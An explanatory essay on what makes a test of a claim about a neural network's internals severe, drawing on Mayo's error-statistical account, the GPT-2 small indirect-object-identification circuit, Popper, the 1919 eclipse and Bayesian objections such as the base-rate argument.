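# What Counts as a Severe Test of a Claim About a Neural Network's Internals

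## Claims about a network's internals and the evidence offered for them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Developers design the training process that sets the network's parameters, but the resulting mechanisms are as unfamiliar to them as to anyone else. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps for uncovering these mechanisms: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The result is a claim about internals, which is a statement about what some part of the network represents, computes or causes, rather than what the whole network outputs.

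Safety work and regulation may both depend on such claims. Sharkey and colleagues say the field's aims include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting how they will act in untested situations. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic, and Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of evidence for that documentation.

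When a researcher reports a mechanism and presents experiments whose results fit it, a reader needs to know, before relying on the report, whether the experiments would have come out the same way without the mechanism. The results alone do not settle that. Philosophers of statistics call a test severe when a false claim would probably have failed it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where such claims were hard to judge. Chughtai and colleagues and, a year later, Stander and colleagues explained the same behaviour of a neural network by two different mechanisms. Both papers had passed peer review and looked credible, yet they contradicted each other. It took a third paper, by Wu and colleagues, to work out that each was partly right and that differences in experimental method had made the two impossible to compare directly.

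### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it outputs a score called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probability the model assigns to that token coming next. The model keeps one vector of numbers for each input token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information between positions by taking a weighted mix of what it reads at the current and earlier tokens and adding the result to the vector at the current position. An MLP works on each position separately. Since every component adds its output to the same running vector, known as the residual stream, researchers can ask how much any one component contributed to the final scores. The numbers the model computes along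 the way are called activations.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) makes one of the most closely examined claims in the field, about how GPT-2 small handles a simple piece of grammar. OpenAI released the model in 2019, and it is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Researchers number both from zero, so head 9.6 is the head numbered 6 in the layer numbered 9. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues called this task indirect object identification (IOI), since Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and things, and scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Over 100,000 sentences,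 GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, so its ability to do the task is not in doubt.

### What each method measures

Suppose a researcher suspects that, by the end of the sentence, the model's activations encode the fact that "John" occurred twice. The easiest check is a probe. The researcher records activations at one place in the network on many sentences, labels each sentence with its repeated name, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. The probe's accuracy measures how well a classifier outside the network can decode the repeated name from those activations.

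Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need a concept chosen in advance. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. SAEs are appealing partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the model's vectors have dimensions. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, where x is the original activation vector, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, a lists how strongly each dictionary direction is active, and λ is the weight on keeping that list sparse. Researchers call each direction a feature and usually label it by reading the texts on which it is most active. The objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few features,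 but it has no term for whether those features match concepts or for what the model does with those concepts.

Ablation and activation patching change the network while it runs. Zhang and colleagues describe both with one formula. If F is an output of interest, such as the logit difference, and o is the activation of some component, the component's effect is F with o replaced by a new value, minus F with o unchanged. In ablation, the new value is zero or an average. In patching, it comes from a run on another input, such as the same sentence with different names. Both methods measure how much the output changes under that particular replacement. Steering is a related method in which the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations, scaled by some strength, and checks whether the model's behaviour shifts, for example towards refusing requests.

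A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a behaviour. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) note in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that naming this subset is not enough to run it as a model, because its components still take inputs from components outside it. The researcher has to decide what to supply in place of those outside inputs, usually ablated or patched values. Faithfulness then measures how closely the circuit, run in this way, reproduces the full network's behaviour on the task.

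### The IOI circuit as first published

Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small follows a three-step algorithm: find all the names so far (Mary, John, John), remove any name that occurs more than once, and output the remaining name. They searched for the heads responsible by working backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. Path patching replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to a chosen destination, with the other heads frozen.

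Patching the path from head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 to the logits greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads mostly attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. They also seem to copy whatever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed name vectors through the heads' weights, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They then looked for the heads that determine where these three attend, then the heads that feed those, and so on back towards the input. The search ended with 26 heads in seven groups.

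| Group | Heads | Role that Wang and colleagues assign |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same job by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry a signal to the end of the sentence that steers attention away from "John" |
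| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Push down the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation over sentences with three unrelated names. The remaining circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, the source of the often-repeated figure of 87%. They left the MLPs in place. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them destroyed the behaviour, and Wang and colleagues do not explain what the MLPs contribute.

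They also acknowledged that the 87% proves little. A cut-down circuit with half as many heads scored about as well. A complete circuit should also keep matching the model when the same heads are removed from both. The full circuit did so for randomly chosen sets of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly all of the original effect. Shi and colleagues later ran three strict statistical tests on the circuit, and it passed none.

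### Ordering claims by strength

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The bottom rung is for associations, the middle one for the effects of interventions, and the top one for counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. A finer scale is useful for claims about internals. From weakest to strongest, these claims are that a property can be read from the activations, that a component matters to the behaviour, that the network causally uses a particular direction, that the network implements a stated algorithm, and that a mechanism is absent.

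A successful probe shows only that a property can be decoded from the network's activations. If a classifier can tell from layer 8 which name occurred twice, the information is there, but it might be a by-product that no later component uses. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe that predicts refusal. The result supports the claim that "refusal is decodable from this layer", but it doesn't show whether the layer computes refusal or whether something earlier drives both the activations and the refusal.

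Ablation and patching can show that a component matters. If patching head 9.6 changes the model's answer, the head affects IOI behaviour on the tested prompts under that replacement. But other routes may exist, so head 9.6 may not be *the* mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to other prompts. The size of the effect also does not show what the head transmits. To find that out for the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from two kinds of altered sentence, since one kind could not separate the position of the repeated name from its identity. When the first "John" and "Mary" were swapped, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99. When the positions were kept and the names randomised, it fell only to 2.45. So the heads mostly transmit where the repeated name stood, and to a lesser degree which name it was.

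Steering is often the evidence for claims that a network uses a particular direction. If adding a direction makes a model refuse more, Joshi and colleagues accept this as evidence of a control handle, which can be valuable in itself. They do not accept it as evidence that the model's own computation uses a refusal variable at that location, because the added direction may mix several concepts or act by a shortcut that the unmodified model never takes. A claim may also hold for only some kinds of text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a "refusal" feature that researchers had identified on chat-formatted text and that failed to carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

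The claim that a network implements a stated algorithm is much stronger. It specifies the parts, their roles and how they combine, and it implies that nothing important has been left out. High faithfulness is far from enough to establish all this. Lin and Liu (2026) make the point in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* with the slogan "validation is not identification". Wang and colleagues give the example of an imaginary model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which suffices for the task. Each circuit on its own is perfectly faithful, but a researcher who found only one would have missed half the mechanism.

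Researchers who build an algorithm out of measurements on one head at a time assume that each head's effect stays the same when other heads change. If patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5, for example, they assume the head will still contribute 0.5 after another head upstream has changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that two mechanisms can give the same results on every single-head measurement but different results when both heads change together. The assumption holds up well in the IOI circuit, where the paper found that changing an S-inhibition head shifted the effect of the downstream name mover by a median of about 2.6%.

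Better evidence for an algorithm is a prediction that would be surprising if the algorithm were wrong. If GPT-2 small works by discarding repeated names, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model rated the wrong name more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they inserted a sentence about John instead, as a control, the error rate was 0.4%. This is decent support for the second step of the algorithm but little evidence about the 26 heads, since any mechanism that relied on detecting repeated names would have made the same errors, whichever components carried it out. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

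A claim that a mechanism is absent is the hardest to support, because it covers every part of the network and every input on which the mechanism might operate. A full account of how a model handles IOI would not show that it has no other way of handling names elsewhere. A null result is weak evidence of absence unless the search was good at detecting mechanisms that are present. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by just 5%, because the backup heads took over. A researcher who had started with that experiment could easily have concluded that the three heads play no part in the task. Similarly, Lan and colleagues warn that an SAE feature labelled with some concept may not activate on inputs where the concept is present, so its inactivity does not show that the model lacks the concept.

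Published claims are often worded more strongly than this scale supports. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, which language models annotated under human oversight, Joshi and colleagues found that 47% to 54% of the claims used language that can be read as stronger than the method allows. The most common case was a patching result described with a word like "encodes" or as "the circuit". They note that this measures wording and does not show that the findings are unreliable. A policymaker who read only the abstract would still be left with the stronger claim.

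Evidence for claims about internals can mislead in several ways. A method may give its usual positive result even on a network that lacks the mechanism. Two incompatible explanations may pass all the same tests. A feature's label may fit the examples its finder looked at but describe the feature badly everywhere else. An intervention may change the output by a route the network does not normally use, or change nothing because another component compensates. The analyst's choices may also determine the result. When Mahale varied only defensible settings in an analysis of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, 73.2% of pairs of analyses led to different statements about the model. Finally, a search may find nothing because it had little chance of detecting what was there.

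## Severity: what Popper and Mayo require of a test

Evidence that misleads in any of these ways fits the claim, but would probably fit about as well if the claim were false. The philosopher Karl Popper saw the same problem in the evidence for the theories of Marx, Freud and Adler, whose followers found confirmations everywhere because the theories could accommodate almost any observation. He concluded that agreement with observation supports a theory only when it comes from a severe test, meaning a serious attempt to refute the theory. He called a theory that survived such attempts "corroborated".

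Severity requires more than falsifiability, the idea Popper is better known for. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Astrology is falsifiable, since many of its predictions have turned out wrong. So is "head 9.6 copies names", even if no one has run an experiment that could show it to be false.

Popper never defined severity precisely. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo recounts in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that he and his followers tried for decades to define it through novelty, for example by requiring that a theory predict data nobody yet had. That requirement would exclude Mercury's orbit as evidence for Einstein's theory, because astronomers knew about the oddity in the orbit long before the theory explained it, yet the orbit is still strong evidence. Popper also proposed formal measures of corroboration, but Mayo notes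 in *Severe Testing* (2025) that he denied anyone could fully formalise how stringently a test had probed a theory.

Popper rejected induction, so he treated corroboration as a report on a theory's past performance that gives no grounds for relying on the theory. But calling a test severe means claiming that it would probably have shown the theory to be false if it were. As Mayo points out, Popper could not make this claim about a test's reliability under his own principles.

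Mayo dropped Popper's ban on induction. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she rebuilt the idea of severity on error probabilities, which measure how often a method leads to mistaken conclusions. Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had put these probabilities at the centre of statistics between the wars. *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety* (Roberts, 2013) sums up the book's core commitments as the claims that all scientific evidence takes the form of severe tests and that severity requires low error probabilities. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) supplied formulas for standard statistical tests.

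### Two conditions and two principles

On this account, a hypothesis H passes a severe test with data x if two conditions hold:

- **S1:** x agrees with H.
- **S2:** with high probability, the test would have produced a result that agreed less well with H than x does, had H been false.

The severity of the test is the probability in S2. Researchers usually report evidence for S1 and leave readers to assess S2 themselves. For instance, the IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness satisfies S1, but measuring it was not a severe test of that particular list of 26 heads, since a circuit with half as many heads was about as faithful.

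Mayo separates a weak principle from a strong one. The weak principle is that we have no evidence for a claim if we have done nothing to rule out the ways it could be false, or if our method was practically guaranteed to find agreement. Her example is a set of cancer trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, in which over 100 patients signed up for chemotherapy chosen by a prediction model. The usual check on such a model is to hold back some of the data and see how well the model predicts them. The developers' version of this check could hardly have failed because, according to a student who raised the alarm, they had removed over half of the original samples and kept the ones that fitted best. When two outside researchers kept the held-back data properly separate, the model predicted no better than chance.

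The strong principle is that passing a test is evidence for a claim if the test was highly capable of finding flaws in the claim and found few or none. Mayo illustrates this with her own weight. Before a trip to Britain she weighs herself on three scales, and when she returns all three show a gain of at least four pounds. All three also respond correctly when she picks up three copies of a one-pound book. She could be wrong about the gain only if three separate scales weighed the books correctly but all went wrong when weighing her.

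The weak principle is much easier to accept, and Mayo says that readers who accept only that principle can still agree with much of her account. Popper in effect accepted only the weak principle. But it can only disqualify evidence, so anyone who wants to base a safety decision on a claim about a network's internals also needs the strong principle.

### The water-temperature example

Mayo illustrates the arithmetic with an imaginary water plant. Its cooling system, repaired after an accident, should keep the mean temperature of the discharged water at or below 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Engineers take 100 readings at random times. Individual readings have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the mean of the 100 is 152.

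A mean of 100 readings varies much less than a single reading. Its standard deviation, known as the standard error, is 10/√100 = 1 degree. If the true mean is μ, the sample mean follows a normal distribution centred on μ with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The engineers test the null hypothesis that μ is at most 150 against the alternative that it is higher, and they reject the null if the sample mean reaches 152, two standard errors above the limit. The sample mean only just reaches 152, so they reject the null.

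A conventional report could end there. Mayo goes on to work out how far above 150 the engineers may put the true mean. Consider the claim that it is above 151. A sample mean of 152 agrees with this, so S1 holds. For S2, suppose the claim is false and take the case hardest to tell apart from it, a true mean of exactly 151. The severity is the probability of a sample mean no higher than the one observed:

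SEV(μ > 151) = Pr(X̄ ≤ 152; μ = 151) = Pr(Z ≤ 1) = 0.84

Here X̄ is the sample mean, Z is a standard normal variable, and the semicolon means "calculated as if". If the true mean were lower than 151, a cooler sample would be more probable still, so 0.84 is the worst case. For any threshold μ₁, observed mean x̄, standard deviation σ and sample size n, the formula is:

SEV(μ > μ₁) = Pr(X̄ ≤ x̄; μ = μ₁) = Pr(Z ≤ (x̄ − μ₁)/(σ/√n))

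| Claim about the true mean | Severity if the sample mean is 152 | Severity if the sample mean is 153 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 150 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Above 151 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Above 152 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| Above 153 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

With a sample mean of 152, the engineers have good evidence that the water is over the limit but very poor evidence that it is above 153, which Mayo imagines as a full emergency for the ecosystem. If the true mean were 153, 84% of samples would have had a higher mean than theirs.

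The same 100 readings therefore test one claim severely and another hardly at all. Severity also changes with the result, as the last column shows, and with the design of the test. If the engineers had taken 400 readings, the standard error would be half a degree, and a result two standard errors over the limit would be 151. That result is as statistically significant as 152 was with 100 readings, but the severity for "above 151" is now 0.5 instead of 0.84. Mayo and Spanos therefore write severity as a function, SEV(test, outcome, claim). Calling activation patching a severe test is incomplete without specifying the outcome and the claim.

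### P-values, power and posterior probability

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. In the water example it is Pr(X̄ ≥ 152; μ = 150), or about 0.02. The severity for the claim "above 150" is one minus the p-value, or about 0.98. The two numbers therefore give the same information about whether there is any excess, but reporting only the p-value does not show how large an excess the data support.

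Power is the probability that a test will reject the null hypothesis if the true value differs from it by a given amount. The engineers' test has a power of 0.84 against a true mean of 153. Mayo and Spanos show that the more easily a mean of 153 would produce a rejection, the less a bare rejection supports a mean above 153. It is therefore a mistake to infer from the test's high power and positive result that the mean is probably about that high. With a sample mean right at the cut-off, the severity for the claim that the mean is above 153 is just 1 − 0.84 = 0.16. Power also stays the same whatever the engineers observe. If the sample mean had been 156, the power against 153 would still be 0.84, but the severity for "above 153" would be 0.999.

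"Attained power" is power recalculated with the observed value in place of the cut-off. Mayo and Spanos equate severity with attained power only when the test fails to reject. In *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, Glymour objects to people who describe severity as attained power, because after a rejection the two quantities are opposite tails of one distribution and add up to 1, and Mayo and Spanos do not disagree about this arithmetic.

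Severity describes "how well probed" a claim is, in Mayo and Spanos's phrase, and calculating it requires no prior probability. A posterior probability, which is the probability of a claim given the data, does require a prior, the claim's probability before the data came in. A severity of 0.84 does not mean that there is an 84% chance the water is above 151. If the plant's long record made such a temperature extremely implausible, the posterior could be low while the severity stayed at 0.84. A claim can also be probable before it has been properly tested. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probable, if not necessary, well before experiments tested for it properly around 2012. Low severity is not evidence that a claim is false. With a sample mean of 152, "above 152" and "152 or below" both have a severity of 0.5, and the engineers have good evidence for neither.

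### When the result is not significant

Suppose instead that the sample mean is 151. This falls short of the cut-off, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis, and the plant's managers might want to announce that the water is within the limit. To assess claims of this kind, Mayo uses the other tail of the distribution:

SEV(μ ≤ μ₁) = Pr(X̄ > x̄; μ = μ₁)

The severity for "at most 150" is only 0.16, because a true mean of 150 would produce a sample hotter than 151 just 16% of the time. The test was therefore unlikely to produce clearer evidence of a slight excess. The result is stronger evidence against larger excesses. The severity is 0.84 for "at most 152" and 0.98 for "at most 153", because a true mean of 153 would almost certainly have produced a hotter sample.

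The companion rule is that a non-significant result is good evidence that an effect is smaller than a given size only if an effect of that size would very probably have produced a larger result. Mayo and Spanos found a rougher version in papers Neyman wrote in the 1950s. He would count a failure to reject as confirmation only if the test had high power, say 0.95, against the departure that mattered. Power is a rough measure here because it is the same for every non-significant result. In the water example, the power against a true mean of 151 is 0.16, but the severity with which the result supports "at most 151" would be 0.98 for a sample mean of 149 and 0.17 for a sample mean of 151.95.

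### Four kinds of mistake

Mayo lists four main mistakes that a test may need to guard against: taking noise for a real effect, inferring an effect of the wrong size, relying on a statistical model whose assumptions do not hold, and drawing an unwarranted substantive claim from a statistical result. The calculations so far address the first two. They assume that the 100 readings are independent and that the mean temperature is what the engineers want to know.

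Suppose the water runs hot and cold in long spells, so neighbouring readings are similar and the 100 readings carry only as much information as 25 independent ones. The standard error is then 2 degrees instead of 1, and the severity for "above 150" drops from 0.98 to 0.84. The engineers could not detect this from their original calculation. They would have to test the independence assumption separately, for instance by checking whether hot readings tend to follow hot readings.

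A substantive claim can be wrong even when the statistics behind it are sound. Mayo gives the example of hormone replacement therapy. Many studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause, and many doctors concluded that the hormones protected the heart. A large randomised trial then found that hormones raised the risk. The association in the earlier studies was real, but the women who chose hormones were already healthier, better educated and less often obese. More studies of the same design would have kept finding the same association. Claims about internals often involve a similar inference. For example, a researcher might measure a fall in the logit difference after patching and conclude that "the model discards repeated names", which is a substantive claim about what produces the measured effect.

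S2 is also why Mayo tests piecemeal. To assess severity, a researcher has to know how the test would behave if the claim were false. This is manageable for a narrow question, such as whether the true mean is above 150, because each possible value of the mean implies definite probabilities for the sample. For a large theory, "false" covers every rival, including those nobody has thought of, and no one can calculate how often those would have produced the same data. So Mayo breaks an inquiry into local questions and looks for one kind of error at a time. Passing a test of one question doesn't count as passing a test of the others, but the combined case can still be stronger than any of its parts, as with the three scales, any one of which might be wrong.

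### Why selection lowers severity

Mayo often tells the story of a Texan who fires at the side of a barn, then paints a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes. The holes agree perfectly with the claim that he is a good shot, but they would do so even if he were a terrible one, because some cluster is always the tightest.

Selective reporting reduces severity by an amount that we can calculate. Suppose the engineers had collected 20 independent sets of 100 readings and reported only the hottest, with its mean of 152. If the true mean were 150, the chance that any one set's mean stayed below 152 would be about 0.977. The chance that all 20 did would be 0.977 to the power of 20, or about 0.63. The severity for "above 150" is therefore only 0.63, even though the reported readings are the same as before. A reader could not calculate this without knowing about the other 19 sets. Mayo uses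 the term "biasing selection effects" for choices of data, hypotheses or test criteria that reduce severity or make it impossible to assess.

It may be possible to measure the effect of selection even when nobody can calculate it. A nineteenth-century scientist named Playfair noticed that the specific gravities of three forms of carbon were all roots of carbon's atomic weight. He extended the rule to other elements, but had to adjust the formula in half the cases to make it fit. The philosopher C. S. Peirce checked this by pairing the specific gravities of some elements with the atomic weights of others, so that any agreement had to be accidental. He found about as many agreements as Playfair had. Playfair's law might still have been true, but he would have found support for it with his method either way. Interpretability researchers now run similar checks on networks known to lack the claimed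 mechanism.

Mayo objects to using the same data to form a claim and to support it only when the procedure would probably have led to the claim even if it were false. Counting the people in a room and then stating the number is acceptable, even though the same count both forms and supports the claim.

### From the 1919 eclipse to general relativity

Popper's favourite example of a severe test was the eclipse of 29 May 1919. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted that starlight grazing the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Newton's law of gravity gave 0.87 arcseconds, assuming that light has mass. Stars that close to the sun are visible only during a total eclipse, so astronomers took telescopes to Sobral in Brazil and to the island of Principe off West Africa. They photographed the stars around the darkened sun and compared their positions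 with those in night-time photographs of the same stars.

Mayo splits what followed into three questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether the deflection was larger than Newton's value of 0.87 arcseconds. The Sobral plates gave 1.98 arcseconds with a standard error of 0.18, and the Principe plates gave 1.61 with a standard error of 0.45. By the formula used for the water plant, the Principe result alone supports a deflection larger than Newton's with a severity of about 0.95. The Sobral result is about six standard errors above Newton's value, which puts the larger deflection beyond reasonable doubt. These figures assume that the telescopes did not produce the shift. The astronomer Arthur Eddington described a check in which a different field of stars, photographed at the same altitude but away from the sun, showed no appreciable displacement.

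A failure to find the deflection would have meant much less. A change of focus badly blurred one set of plates from Sobral. If all the plates had been blurred like this, the astronomers would have seen no deflection whether or not Einstein was right. Mayo thinks some of Popper's followers, and perhaps Popper himself, missed this when they praised the theory for making a prediction whose failure would have refuted it.

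The next question was whether the sun's gravity caused the deflection. Several physicists tried to save Newton's law by finding another cause. One suggested that the sun's outer atmosphere had refracted the light, but an atmosphere dense enough to do so would have made passing comets explode. Oliver Lodge had announced in advance that he would find a Newtonian explanation if the deflection appeared, but his proposal needed a different constant for each case. All these critics built their hypotheses to fit a result they already knew. Mayo does not object to this, because each hypothesis then had to pass other tests that it would probably fail if it were false, and none passed.

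The eclipse did not settle whether general relativity as a whole is correct. The philosopher John Earman observed that nobody in 1919 could confidently rule out an unexplored theory of gravity that predicted the same bending. Mayo agrees, and concludes that only a small part of the theory had passed a severe test, namely that light is deflected by roughly the amount Einstein predicted. Precise measurements had to wait until the 1960s, when astronomers could use radio waves from quasars instead of starlight. By then physicists had many rival relativistic theories to tell apart, and they went back to testing one effect at a time.

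## Objections to severity and the replies

Mayo's account has had critics since she published it in 1996. Many are Bayesians, who assign each hypothesis a prior probability and update it with data. Mayo works in the frequentist tradition, which treats probability as long-run frequency and so assigns no probability to most scientific hypotheses. Readers of a claim about a network's internals usually want to know how likely it is to be true, which severity does not measure.

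### Passing claims that are probably false

Suppose researchers test 10,000 claims about a network's internals, and one in 100 is true. True claims pass the test 90% of the time and false ones 5% of the time. Then 90 of the 100 true claims pass, along with 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so only about 15% of the passing claims are true. Yet every passing claim passed with a severity of 0.95, because a false claim would have failed 95% of the time.

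The philosopher Colin Howson, in *Error Probabilities in Error* (1997), used an example of this kind to argue that Mayo's rule of inference is unsound. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people, so a randomly chosen person who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

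1. A classical statistician, in the tradition of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, should use a hypothesis test to decide whether this person is ill.
2. Given the positive result, the statistician should then believe that the person is ill.
3. The probability that the person is ill is about 2%.
4. Rules that lead people to believe something so improbable are unsound.

If all four premises are true, the rules of classical statistics are unsound, and so is Mayo's account, which builds on them. Making the test more severe does not necessarily help. Spanos (2010), in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, works through an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Only two in 100,000 healthy people test positive, but only one person in ten million has the disease, so someone who tests positive still has a 0.4% probability of being ill.

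In *Error Statistics and Learning From Error* (1997), Mayo rejects the first premise. Neyman and Pearson developed their tests for hypotheses that have no known frequency of being true. When that frequency is known, she says, a frequentist can use it too. Spanos adds that "Joan has the disease" is not a statistical hypothesis, because a statistical hypothesis concerns an unknown feature of the process that generated the data, such as the proportion of people who are ill. The example gives all the proportions in advance, so the 2% follows from them by deduction. Dethier finds the same distinction in Fisher, Neyman and modern textbooks, and concludes that Howson's charge of unsoundness rests on a misunderstanding.

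Mayo also argues that Howson misapplies her rule. She imagines a screening test that gives an abnormal result for almost all women with breast cancer and for only 1% of women with no breast disease. An abnormal result is good evidence of some breast disease, but it may be poor evidence of cancer, because benign conditions could often produce it too. Assessing severity requires considering every way the claim could be false, and Howson's example includes only one.

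But the same objection applies to the weaker claim that some disease is present, and Mayo accepts that here she and Howson simply disagree. If only five women in 10,000 have the disease, a woman with an abnormal result is still about 95% likely to be free of it. By Howson's standard, Mayo says, the result is good evidence that the woman is healthy, and no result of this test could indicate disease. Her criticism is fair against anyone who equates good evidence with a high posterior probability, but many Bayesians count a result as evidence for a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability. The abnormal result raises the probability of disease from 0.05% to about 5%, which could easily justify a second test.

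Achinstein makes the objection more carefully. He grants that a frequentist need not commit Howson's fallacy, but holds that passing a severe test is not a good enough reason to believe a claim with a low posterior probability. In her *Response to Howson and Laudan* (1997), Mayo had already disputed that posterior probabilities are what everybody wants. Dethier defends her with a lottery example. A ticket in a fair lottery of 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of losing, but someone who believes it will lose purely because of the odds would believe the same about the winning ticket. The belief is very probable but does not depend on the facts about that ticket. Error probabilities measure this kind of dependence, and Dethier thinks knowledge requires it as well as a high probability.

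Mayo's own counterexample concerns Isaac, a student from Fewready, a town where only one resident in 1,000 is ready for college. Isaac passes a readiness test that is wrong 5% of the time for both ready and unready students. By Howson's arithmetic, he is still about 98% likely to be unready, so passing does little to show that he is ready. Mayo objects to assigning Isaac a probability simply because he comes from a population with that rate. According to *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014), a post on her blog, Achinstein answered that he meant epistemic probability, which concerns what it is reasonable to believe. Dethier doubts that the case would persuade a committed Bayesian, who can say that choosing a sensible prior is a separate problem.

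Whether a base rate applies to a claim about internals depends on how the researcher arrived at the claim. Wang and colleagues identified three name movers among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For a head drawn at random, 3 in 144 is a legitimate frequency even by Mayo's standards. But path patching singled out head 9.6, so the rate among all heads is a poor guide to whether that head is a name mover.

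Spanos also denies that the false-positive rate of a medical test is an error probability in the classical sense, since error probabilities depend on sample size and belong to tests of unknown parameters. This reply defends classical statistics but is of little help to interpretability researchers, because many of their tests resemble the medical one. A claim passes or fails a fixed procedure, and the researcher estimates the false-pass rate by running the procedure on cases where the claim is false.

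So the arithmetic holds even though Howson's conclusion does not. Researchers rarely know the base rate of true claims about internals, but they can calculate how low it would have to be to matter. With the rates in the first example, a claim that passes is more likely false than true if fewer than about 5.3% of the tested claims are true. A second test with the same rates would raise the share of true claims among those that pass from 15% to about 77%, if the two tests do not tend to make the same mistakes. A developer deciding whether to release a model may need a prior as well as a severe test.

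### Whether severity matters after the data are in

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data. Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, according to which the likelihoods contain all the evidence an experiment provides about the hypotheses. But severity also depends on results that did not occur, such as the hotter samples the engineers at Mayo's water plant might have drawn. If the likelihood principle is correct, severity should not affect how we weigh the result of a finished experiment.

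Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, accept this but still think Bayesians should care about severity. They measure evidence by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of H₁ means the data are ten times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. The number is the same whether or not the test was severe, so they locate severity in the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. A good design is likely to give strong evidence for one of the hypotheses and unlikely to give misleading evidence.

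They quantify the first of these by the expected size of the logarithm of the Bayes factor:

E[|log BF₁₀|] = ∫ p(y) |log BF₁₀(y)| dy

Here y is a possible set of data, and p(y) is its probability before the experiment. In their example, two groups of 20 patients receive different treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder. A vague hypothesis puts the success rate of the first treatment below 50% and that of the second above 50%. A specific hypothesis puts them at 20–30% and 70–80%. When each is compared with a model that allows any success rates, the expected value is 3.14 for the vague hypothesis and 6.32 for the specific one. If a quarter of the first group and three quarters of the second recover, the Bayes factors are 3.89 and 16.53. The specific hypothesis receives more support because its prediction was riskier, and its Bayes factor would have fallen quickly towards zero if the results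 had been much different.

Van Dongen and colleagues calculate how often a planned experiment would produce misleading evidence, meaning evidence that favours the wrong hypothesis. With 36 people in each of two groups and a real, moderate difference between them, a Bayes factor would favour "no difference" 9.6% of the time and be inconclusive 55.1% of the time. With 190 people per group, the chance of misleading evidence drops to 1% or less.

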